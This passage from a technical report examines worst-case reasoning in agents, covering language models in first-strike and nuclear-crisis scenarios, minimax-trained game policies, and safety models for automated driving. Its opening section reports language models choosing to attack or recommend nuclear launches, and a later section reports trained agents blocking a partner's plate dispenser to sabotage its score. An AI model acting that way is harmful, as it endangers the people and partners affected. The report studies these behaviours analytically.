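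League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that their results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since the models had no assigned goals and could write any move, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Both explanations could also be true, if models learn a range of threats from their training text and use them when they have a goal of winning.

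### Fear or obedience

None of these models learned by minimax training. Companies train them mainly to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, so nothing in the process rewards preparing for the most harmful opponent. Their behaviour can show at most what a model does when someone presents it with a worst case, not what the worst-case rule does to an agent.

A language model's decision to attack is hard to interpret when its briefing says that the other side is certain to attack. Any agent that believes the briefing will be above its threshold for striking first. The model may be fearful by disposition, or it may be accepting the story it was given, as players in a game normally do. In the red-button experiments, nobody told the participants that the other player would attack, and nearly half of them attacked anyway.

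Small changes in a prompt may matter as much as its premise. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) asks a model to advise the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a crisis. The nine earlier rounds are fixed, and the researchers vary only the language of the prompt. The title suggests that language alone can change the advice. Because the opponent has no nuclear weapons, fear of nuclear retaliation can't be the reason for a launch.

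Researchers could separate fear from obedience by telling a model the odds of attack. For example, a prompt could describe the first-strike game with its payoffs and put the chance of attack at 5 per cent. The expected payoff would then be 9.5 for waiting and 5.8 for striking, so a model that weighed the odds would wait and one that planned for the worst would strike. Researchers could then raise the stated chance to see where the model switches, add an instruction to assume the worst, and make a surprise attack more or less damaging. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

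League and Dawson propose a related experiment that would run one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model, varying whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a list. Adding a condition in which the opponent cannot attack would take little extra effort. When people were tested in that condition, only one in 26 pressed the button.

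## What minimax-trained policies do with well-meaning partners

Unlike the language models in the last section, some smaller programs were trained with minimax or something close to it, and researchers have paired them with well-meaning partners. Because these programs prepare for the worst, they may get less reward than they could have, refuse to cooperate, abandon a shared task, or attack their partners. The experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the milder outcomes but very little about attacks.

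### A worst-case choice of partner

Ad hoc teamwork means working with teammates one has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train a policy against an adversary that sets the probability of drawing each partner from a fixed set so that the policy's average reward is as low as possible. The adversary can't change what the partners do, so they keep their own aims, whereas under minimax-Q they would be treated as wanting to do harm.

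The researchers compared five ways of choosing training partners:

- maximin utility, which is the adversary described above;
- minimax regret, in which the adversary instead maximises the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible reward;
- population best response, in which every partner in the set is equally likely;
- fictitious play, in which the partners are earlier versions of the policy itself;
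- self-play, in which the policy meets only its current copies.

Villin and colleagues first trained policies to play a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players score 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that copies the policy's last move and one that cooperates until the policy defects. They then tested the policies with 512 new partners, generated by randomly altering the nine.

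| Training method | Average score with new partners | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Population best response | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random moves | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The maximin policy has the best average and the best worst case, mostly because it defects. Its worst-case score of 3 is the game's security value, since a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round against any partner. Its regret of 9 comes from playing a copy of itself, when both defect in all three rounds and get 3 each, although each could have had 12.

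The scores count only the policy's own payoffs. When the policy defects on a partner who cooperates, it gains 5 and the partner gets nothing, so the harm to the partner appears in the table as a better result. An average of 8.34 is therefore not evidence that the policy is good to work with.

Villin and colleagues trace the defection to what the policy experienced in training. The adversary's best choice was the partner that always defects, so the policy stopped meeting cooperative partners and never learned how to respond to one. In the newcomer game, A kept its false belief because it struck before the newcomers could act. The minimax policy lacked evidence about cooperative partners because the training procedure removed them, and it could not have gathered that evidence by behaving differently.

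With partners who cooperate first, another policy could do better overall and have the same worst case. But a policy that must get the full 3 from a permanent defector can never be the first to cooperate, because it would lose a point by trying. Two copies of any such policy will therefore defect against each other to the end. More training with cooperative partners would not change this, because one copy has to accept a small loss in the worst case before they can cooperate.

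Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for partners outside the training set. If each new partner's choices differ from those of some training partner by less than ε, the policy's worst score falls by less than εT²M/2, where T is the number of rounds and M is the largest reward in a round. In this test ε was 0.5, so the limit on the fall is 11.25 points, far more than the policy's guaranteed 3. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, and the policy kept its 3 points only because defection earns them against any partner.

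### The same training in a kitchen

The second test used a video game in which two cooks make tomato soup in a cramped kitchen, and both get 20 points for each soup they deliver. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners whose preferences could range from caring about the teammate's reward slightly more than their own to mildly resenting it. For evaluation, they trained ten new partners in the same way and also used partners from Melting Pot, an existing set of benchmark scenarios.

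| Training method | New partners: average | New partners: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
| Minimax regret | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| Population best response | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Fictitious play | 152 | 17 | 122 | 41 |
| Self-play | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

The cautious policy was the better teammate here. With its worst new partner, it earned about three soups' worth of points, while the self-play policy earned less than one soup's worth. Since both cooks earn points for every soup, a high score for the policy is also good for its partner, which was not true in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

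Cooking is still the best response to the worst partner in a kitchen, who is clumsy or selfish, but the worst partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a defector, and the best response to a defector is to defect. A similar difference explains why a maximin player attacked in the first-strike game and held back in Chicken. In the first-strike game, a single partner who always strikes would be enough to make a maximin policy strike everyone, however many peaceful partners were in the set.

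Pessimism may not fully explain the kitchen results. With the training partners, the maximin policy averaged 267 and the population best response averaged 210, even though the population best response is trained to maximize that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix of partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. They also made the adversary pick a random partner 5 per cent of the time, so the policy kept training with partners the adversary would otherwise have dropped. The results come from three training runs per method, all with the same partners.

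### Starting without trust

A cautious agent could also begin by assuming the worst and relax as it gains experience. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, built an agent called ARCTIC that does this. It plans as if its opponent were a mix of one that does whatever hurts ARCTIC most and one that rewards cooperation. The weight on the cooperative opponent, ε, is called "risk capital", the amount the agent can risk losing. It starts at 0. After each round, ε rises by the amount the agent expected to earn above its security value, or falls by the shortfall.

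The ARCTIC test used a stag hunt with payoffs in the same order as those of the first-strike game. Mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays 0.75, mutual defection pays 0.25 and cooperating with a defector pays 0. The equivalent of the strike threshold is 1/2. The table gives the agent's total payoff over 100 rounds.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an ordinary learner | With a permanent defector |
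|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 99.53 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| ARCTIC, starting with ε = 0 | 27.02 | 94.31 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, starting with ε = 1 | 73.36 | 95.19 | 24.60 |

Ordinary learners get almost everything from each other and almost nothing from a defector, which takes about 75 points from them. ARCTIC protects itself well against the defector, but two copies that start with no trust earn 27 points each, barely more than the 25 they would get by defecting throughout. They lose nearly three quarters of what they could have earned, even though neither aims to harm the other.

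When ARCTIC starts with full trust, it scores a quarter of a point less against the defector and 46 points more with its copy. The loss is small because the agent withdraws its trust soon after being betrayed. As with the newcomers, the loss would not be small if the first betrayal destroyed the agent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners defect on each other and get 25 each. ARCTIC scored 34 with its copy, or 45 if it started with full trust, while full cooperation would have given 75. Roman and colleagues also trained an agent that always believed cooperation would be rewarded. It scored 55 with its copy, but only 10 against a permanent defector, which scored 70. Trusting by default can therefore leave an agent well below its security value of 25.

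Roman and colleagues prove that an agent that wants to cooperate must give up some safety, but that a small loss can be enough to reach full cooperation. Suppose the partner repays cooperation in the next round, and the expected gain equals what the agent put at risk. An agent willing to risk 1 per cent can cooperate with a probability of 1 per cent in each of the first two rounds, then 2, 3, 5 and 8 per cent, with each figure the sum of the previous two. From the twelfth round, it can cooperate every time. An agent that will risk nothing never cooperates, because it has no gains to reinvest.

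ARCTIC requires knowing the security value and what counts as cooperation, and Roman and colleagues say both are harder to establish in larger environments. A partner can also get ARCTIC to accept a bad deal, because it keeps cooperating even when that leaves it only slightly better off than its security value.

### Partners rewarded for failure

In Villin and colleagues' experiments, the adversary chose from existing partners. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary instead learns its own behaviour to lower the other agent's reward. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) why this method fails in cooperative tasks.

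In a game similar to one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, a learner and its partner each get 1 if they choose the same colour, red or blue, and 0 if they choose different colours. The partner also has a third option, which gives both of them −1 whatever the learner does. A partner trained to minimise the learner's reward will always choose the third option, even though it loses as much as the learner. Because the learner then gets −1 for either colour, it has no reason to prefer one and learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call the partner's behaviour self-sabotage.

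Villin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no partner in the set can make all policies score the same. Lauffer and colleagues instead require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the other player might adopt. The third option is never a best response, so the adversary has to choose a colour, and it picks whichever one the learner is less likely to match. The learner does best by choosing at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any partner who meets the condition.

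To enforce the condition during training, the researchers give each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary tries only to raise its own reward while playing with its manipulator. The manipulator chooses moves that teach the adversary habits that will make the learner perform badly. Like LOLA, it anticipates how its own behavior changes what another agent learns. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

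One experiment compared the two kinds of adversary in a game where agents collect red and green coins and are rewarded if they meet holding the same colour. The unconstrained adversary learned to collect no coins, which left every learner with 0. Learners trained against such an adversary from the start also scored 0 in training and in every later test, including tests with partners who were willing to collect coins. Those trained against the constrained adversary scored 0.65 in training and 0.72 or 0.88 against two kinds of constrained attack. The learners trained against the unconstrained adversary withdrew from the game because they never had a partner with whom taking part was worth anything.

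Adversaries that meet the condition also uncover weaknesses that an ordinary partner could expose by accident. In the kitchen game, a policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with one of these adversaries. It had learned to expect both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. A well-meaning partner could sensibly do the same, so a policy that assumes too much about its partner can fail even when that partner is trying to cooperate.

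The condition would not prevent attacks in the first-strike game. Striking is a best response to an opponent who strikes, so an adversary that meets the condition may strike, and the learner's best response is to strike as well. Lauffer and colleagues report a related result for Chicken, where the adversary drives on with or without the condition and forces the learner to give way. Their condition rules out harm that no self-interested agent would do, but it allows attacks made out of fear, because attacking is in an agent's interest if it expects to be attacked.

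The method is slower than ordinary training because the manipulators must predict the effects of learning updates, and there is no proof that the adversaries end up behaving rationally.

### Caution in small amounts

So far the adversary could do anything its rules allowed. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) keeps it close to the other players' equilibrium strategies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player uses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff when the others may deviate by up to a distance ε from their equilibrium strategies. When ε is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when ε is very large, every player uses its maxmin strategy. Such equilibria exist whenever Nash equilibria in randomised strategies do, and in games with finitely many actions they are no harder to compute.

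One example is a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, which ends in disaster if they step out. If both sides use maxmin strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. For a moderate ε, the car slows down and the family waits. Each side gives up little, and the harm is much smaller if either has misjudged the other.

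Lanzetti and colleagues tested their equilibria in small games with payoff tables, in traffic games and in competition between firms. Moderate robustness often raised the players' payoffs, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". Lee and Walrand's two firms also earned more when both were pessimistic, and M3DDPG learned better policies with small changes to teammates' actions. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the idea to games that unfold over time, with an adversary that is penalized for departing from the other players' policies. In some of their simulations, robustness improved both the players' own results and the total. These equilibria were computed for known games, so it remains open whether separate learners would find them.

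Robustness has no such benefit in the first-strike game. If ε measures the difference in the chance of an attack, peace remains an equilibrium only until ε reaches the strike threshold, as with Eichberger and colleagues' degree of pessimism. Mutual attack is an equilibrium at every ε, because if the opponent is already expected to strike, the worst case is also that it strikes. Adding robustness can therefore remove the peaceful equilibrium but never the hostile one. The car in the street does better because it can protect itself without hurting anyone by slowing down, while the first-strike game offers no harmless way to protect oneself.

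*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reports a similar result for large populations of learners. It studies games where the equilibrium with the best payoffs differs from the one that protects best against the worst opponent. In the first-strike game, these are peace and mutual attack, respectively. Under both learning rules in the study, learners who are risk-averse enough settle in the long run on the protective equilibrium, while those who are risk-seeking enough settle on the one with the best payoffs. A level of caution that helps in one kind of game can therefore do harm in another.

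### Harm to a harmless partner

The table groups the harmful behaviour in these experiments by what the agent did. The scores are the partner's. The last column shows the score the partner got, or could have got, with a cooperative agent.

| What the agent did | Which agent | What training rewarded | Partner's score | With a cooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to cooperate with its copy | Maximin policy, Prisoner's Dilemma | Its own reward with the worst partner | 3 | 12 |
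| Refused to cooperate with its copy | ARCTIC with no initial trust, stag hunt | Its own reward, assuming the worst at first | 27 | 99.5 |
| Collected no coins | Ordinary adversary, coin game | The partner's failure | 0 | About 1 |
| Blocked its partner | Kitchen agents trained to be different | Low scores with outsiders | 1.25 | 240 |
| Defected on a trusting partner | ARCTIC with no initial trust, stag hunt | Its own reward, assuming the worst at first | 78.6 | 99.5 |

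The kitchen agents in the fourth row come closest to an open attack. They were trained with adversarial diversity, a method that produces agents with different styles of play by rewarding them for scoring well with their own kind and badly with others. Lauffer and colleagues found that these agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish. An improved version of the method had the same fault. When the researchers added a square to the coin game that penalized both agents 0.1 for every step either one spent on it, the improved agents learned to incur the penalty deliberately when paired with outsiders.

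These agents harmed partners who posed no threat, but not in self-defence. Their training rewarded low joint scores, and blocking the dispenser was an easy way to get them. With Lauffer and colleagues' condition in place, agents trained for the same purpose scored 240 with each other. The episode is evidence that a badly chosen objective can produce hostility, but it provides little evidence about the effects of fear.

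In a defensive attack, an agent that has learned caution meets a harmless partner and chooses to harm it to protect itself. Only ARCTIC's games with the ordinary learner come close to this. The learner cooperated almost all the time with its own copy, so it was no threat to ARCTIC. But against ARCTIC, the learner finished about 21 points below the score it got with its copy, while ARCTIC finished about 5 points below that score. In this stag hunt, when ARCTIC defects on a cooperator, it loses 0.25 points and its partner loses 1. Both losses are therefore consistent with ARCTIC defecting in about 21 of 100 rounds while the learner kept cooperating.

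In the first-strike game, those are 21 unprovoked strikes, but in a hunt they are 21 days spent catching hares, which injures nobody. Roman and colleagues were not looking for attacks, and the learner did not hit back, so their result can't show whether a partner who hit back would have ended up fighting.

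## Reasonable-behaviour limits in automated driving

In Lanzetti and colleagues' street example, the car could guard against a misjudgement by slowing down, which hurt nobody. Automated cars on real roads can usually do the same. But a car that brakes for everything the people around it could possibly do would never get anywhere, so engineers have to decide how much bad driving to allow for. They have expressed these assumptions as equations and numbers, and an industry standard on the subject has existed since 2022.

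### A driver who wants to crash

The most pessimistic assumption about another driver is that they are trying to cause a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses this assumption to find every situation in which the other driver could force a crash whatever the automated car did, so that the car can avoid those situations.

Take an automated car, A, and another car, B. The state z records their relative position and heading and their speeds, and ℓ(z) is the distance between them, which is negative if they overlap. The method calculates V(z, t), the smallest distance the cars will reach within a given time if A does all it can to keep them apart and B does all it can to hit A. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, give the equation as

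∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u_A of min over u_B of ∇V · f(z, u_A, u_B)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z).

Here u_A and u_B are the steering and pedal inputs of drivers A and B, f describes how they change the state, and ∇V · f is the rate at which the safety margin changes. This is the maxmin rule applied at every instant, with B allowed to react to A's choice. The 0 is there because a collision can't be undone, so looking further ahead can only lower V.

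A computer solves the equation backwards in time:

1. It starts with all the states in which the cars are touching.
2. It steps back a moment and adds every state from which B can bring about one of those, whatever A does.
3. It repeats the second step until the set stops growing or covers the period of interest.

As long as A stays outside the resulting backward reachable set, B can't force a crash. The calculation is slow, but engineers can do it in advance, and the car then looks up the answers as it drives.

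An older approach uses the forward reachable set, which is everywhere the other car could reach. A car that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction could be up to 4 metres from its expected position after one second and 36 metres after three, so the area to avoid soon covers the road. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), Leung, Schmerling and colleagues prefer the backward reachable set because it accounts for the automated car's own reactions, such as swerving away when the human swerves towards it.

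Leung and colleagues tested the method on a full-size car that started beside another car and had to swap lanes with it in a short distance. A planner chose a path about three times a second, and a safety layer checked the controls a hundred times a second. When the cars got close to the unsafe set, the safety layer ruled out only the controls that would shrink the margin further and let the planner choose among the rest. They report that the car avoided collisions even when the other driver was careless or tried to hit it. It was about as safe as a version that switched to the strongest evasive action whenever danger was near, and it drove more smoothly.

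Whether planning for a hostile driver forbids driving beside another car depends on how fast the automated car can react and whether it has room to swerve. Suppose car B is 1.5 metres to the side of the automated car, A, and swerves towards it with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If A immediately swerves away equally hard, the gap stays the same. If A takes half a second to react, B has already closed half a metre and is approaching at 2 m/s, so it hits A half a second later. If there is a wall on A's other side, even an instant reaction won't help.

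### Traffic on every side

A second hostile driver can remove the guarantee of safety altogether. In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report on work in progress, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) study an automated car with one car in front and another behind. They let the automated car accelerate and brake a third harder than the other two, but when both of the others were hostile, they found no state in which it was guaranteed to be safe.

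If the car in front brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the car behind accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the space between them shrinks whatever the car in the middle does. If that car has 60 metres to spare in total, it runs out of room in a little over six seconds.

Bahati and colleagues then replaced the hostile follower with a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. The adversary could still choose the follower's reaction time, but no longer its acceleration. Some states were then guaranteed safe again. The researchers warn that such a model will sometimes fail to match what people do.

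Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, had made the same point about ordinary motorways in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. In their example, a car has others on all sides and can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it. They write that every motorway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, so a rule against getting into it "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

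### The robot that froze

Robots that move among pedestrians have had a similar problem, even though their designers did not assume that anyone was hostile. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called it the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. The planners predicted each person's movements separately, and the predictions became less certain the further ahead they went, until the areas people might occupy covered the whole floor.

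In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that a robot could freeze even with perfect predictions of where each person will walk. If several people come towards it shoulder to shoulder, the predicted paths leave no gap, so the robot stops or goes a long way round, although the people would have let it through. People can walk through crowds because they make room for one another. A planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed leaves this out, just as a planner with a fixed uncertainty set leaves out its own effect on others.

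Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. A planner that did not account for cooperation from the people around it behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did. The cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. Accounting for cooperation made the robot both safer and less likely to get stuck.

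Caution can cause problems even when a robot doesn't stop completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. Its examples of poor pacing include an automated car that creeps across a junction and a robot that merges into a stream of pedestrians too quickly.

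### Reasonable care as a formula

The law already limits how much bad behaviour people must allow for. The duty of care requires them to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the extreme worst case, so they assume a reasonable worst case instead. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses these assumptions as numbers.

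Under RSS's five rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it can't see well, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to keep an automated car from ever causing an accident, though it may still be in one.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the distance is

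d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate before it responds, b_min is the least it will then brake, and b_max is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

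- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
- The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the front car could stop instantly, its 25-metre braking distance would no longer be subtracted, and the safe distance would rise from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which does not allow a normal flow of traffic. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,170 cars an hour at 56.5 metres and about 830 at 81.5 metres.

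The formula is still based on the pessimistic assumption that the rear car will accelerate at the worst moment and then brake gently. If that car held its speed before braking, it would need a gap of only 45 metres. With a gap of 56.5 metres, it could avoid hitting a front car that braked at nearly 15 m/s², far harder than most cars can.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond properly by keeping within the acceleration limit during the response time and then braking at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. They extend the proof to several lanes, where no cars collide if all of them respond properly. Each car can also work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest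 limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic.

RSS has a similar formula for the gap between cars side by side. It assumes that both might drift towards each other during the response time and then correct themselves. If both cars accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² during a response time of half a second and then decelerate at the same rate, they need half a metre between them plus a small margin. The hostile driver in the earlier example closed a gap three times as wide.

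Companies can't rely on road tests instead of such a model to show that a car is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and suggest that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and companies would have to restart the test after every change to the planning software.

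Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues show that reachability can express RSS and several rival models. The models differ in who is assumed to be trying to cause the collision and in what each car is allowed to do.

| Safety model | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | Each car may do anything it physically can, including steer into the other |
| Worst-case game | B does anything it can to cause a crash, and A does anything it can to avoid one |
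| Safety Force Field (Nvidia) | Each car follows one of its procedures for stopping, in the unluckiest combination |
| RSS | Each car brakes at a fixed rate |
| Constant motion | Both cars keep their present speed and steering |

Forward reachable sets are even more pessimistic than the worst-case game because they include cases where the automated car itself helps cause the crash.

### Ice, hills and parked cars

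A following distance that is reasonable on a dry road may be far too short on ice. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines RSS. Intel funded the project, and its Mobileye test cars were using the model at the time. Koopman and Osyk worked for a safety company and Weast for Intel.

Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the brakes in the worked example are swapped, so that the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres. But the rear car stays faster than the front car for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 7.5 metres in that time, so it would hit the front car before either had stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their proof that the rear car brakes less hard than the front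 one, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for it.

Varying road conditions are harder to deal with. Koopman and colleagues calculate that, at 25 m/s, a car on ice needs to stay more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. They also describe a valley with ice at the bottom, where the car in front slides down, up the other side and then backwards into the car following it. An automated car that allowed for such conditions everywhere would leave a kilometre in front of it even on a warm summer day.

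One proposal is to divide the conditions a car may meet into many small zones, such as dry and flat or steep and icy. The car assumes the worst case only for the zone it is in, and the proof of safety holds as long as it has identified that zone correctly. The remaining uncertainty is about which zone the car is in, and the car can use probabilities to decide that.

Their example is a row of parked cars. If an automated car always assumed that a child was about to run out from behind each one, they write, there would be gridlock all day and night. Under their scheme, the car would treat a child as unlikely in the middle of the night and more likely if there were children nearby. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow to a crawl. The car's estimate of how likely a child is therefore determines when it plans for the worst.

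### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking and response limits, since these define what a driver may assume about others. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an international engineering association, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model must make about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It does not set the values, so two companies can both follow it and leave different distances to the car ahead.

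The limits could also come from the way people drive. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues change such limits by hand to illustrate their effect. In one example, A is merging into a lane where B is already travelling fast. They restrict how much B can steer and accelerate, which leaves A responsible for finding a large enough gap. In another, they assume that drivers use less of their steering range as they go faster, down to a fifth at top speed. Both changes noticeably alter which states count as unsafe.

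Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, learn the limits from recordings of motorway traffic. They assume that careful drivers never get into a position from which they could not avoid a collision. For each situation, they estimate the smallest set of actions that fits this assumption and the data. They then solve the reachability problem as before, but restrict the other driver to the learned set, so the car plans for the worst that a careful driver would do. They report that the result is less conservative than common safety models.

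### Making other drivers move

So far the automated car has stayed out of other people's way. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a planner that also considers how its actions will change what other drivers do. It chooses the plan u that maximises

R_A(u, h(u)),

where R_A is the car's own reward and h(u) is the response that would be best for the human driver if the car carried out u. The researchers estimate what human drivers want from examples of their driving. The planner is the leader in a Stackelberg game, like the agent that committed itself to waiting in the first-strike game.

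Some of the planner's actions worked as signals, though nobody had programmed it to send them. It moved in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. In a study with human drivers, these actions generally had the intended effect.

The benefit depends on the human noticing the car and preferring to give way. If the planner wrongly expects this, moving in front of somebody can cause a collision, much as two LOLA agents that each expect the other to yield can both end up worse off. The safety layer that Leung, Schmerling and colleagues built in 2020 deals with this by letting the planner nudge towards the other car to show its intent, then limiting the planner's controls if the other driver refuses to make room.

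Companies that run driverless taxis have had to make the same trade-off. Waymo, which operates in several American cities, made its cars more assertive during 2025 because hesitant ones held up traffic. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had delayed the replies.

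In the autumn of 2025 the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. The company later recalled the software to correct the problem. These reports do not show that greater assertiveness was the cause, since a cautious car can also misread a stopped bus. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Koopman and colleagues had used this kind of situation to explain why cars can't plan for every hidden child. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries.

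### Braking can hurt someone too

Two drivers who might collide are usually in a game like Chicken, where a planner that assumes the worst about the other driver gives way. Pessimism on the road therefore mostly causes delays rather than attacks. Other people can exploit a car that always gives way by pulling out or stepping in front of it.

Braking for a threat that isn't there can cause a collision with someone who is driving normally. Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s wrongly detects a threat and brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind has left a two-second gap, or 40 metres. If he takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², he needs a 45-metre gap to avoid a collision, so he hits the automated car at about 6 m/s. If he brakes at 6 m/s² instead, he stops with room to spare.

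Evasive manoeuvres carry the same risk. In one of Trautman's runs, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people, and he warns that highly evasive paths can be dangerous. *Frozone* (2020) notes that a robot that freezes, or keeps moving back and forth because it can't find a safe path, may also collide. RSS limits evasive manoeuvres through its fifth rule, which lets a car brake or swerve to escape another driver's mistake only if it still responds properly to everyone else. For example, it may not swerve into the next lane to avoid a car drifting towards it if somebody is already there.

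### Drivers who break the limits

Any limit on what counts as reasonable leaves some real drivers outside it. In the worked example, suppose the rear car keeps its 56.5 metres but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car also accelerates before it responds and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it is 5 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the front car at about 6 m/s even though it followed the rule.

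Koopman and colleagues list other ways the assumptions can fail. A boulder can fall in front of the leading car, a cargo spill can make the road slippery, or the rear car's own brakes can overheat. The leading car can also swerve and reveal a much slower one just ahead. Owners fit stronger brakes and better tyres, so the hardest braking on public roads may exceed any limit a regulator picks. Learned limits have a further weakness. Leung, Veer and colleagues take theirs from safe encounters, so a driver who causes crashes won't appear in the data.

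Some drivers are hostile. Insurance fraudsters, for instance, brake sharply so that the car behind will hit them. If RSS limits became law, a fraudster could look them up and brake a little harder than the limit.

How much this matters depends on what full protection would require. Full protection against a car that brakes too hard is possible, but it takes 25 metres of road per car, or nearly a third of the lane's capacity. The only full protection against drivers who close in from all sides is to stay off the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the remaining risk and focus on responsibility, arguing that a car that responded properly did not cause the accident. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect the people in the car.

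Leung, Veer and colleagues describe a compromise from other researchers, in which the car relaxes its worst-case assumptions while a driver behaves as predicted and tightens them when he doesn't. This could help with a drunk driver who has been weaving for a mile, but it won't help with a driver who behaves normally until the moment he brakes.

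## Ways to stay protected without striking first

An automated car can plan for bad drivers because its usual protection, slowing down, rarely hurts anyone. In the first-strike game, the protective action is an attack, so an agent that wants peace needs another way to limit its losses. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for poker and for abstract games that the same players play repeatedly. In the first-strike game, an agent using most of these methods would keep the peace at some stakes and attack at others.

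### Minimax regret

Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest possible regret, or shortfall from the best reply to what the other side did, is smallest. These are A's regrets in the first-strike game:

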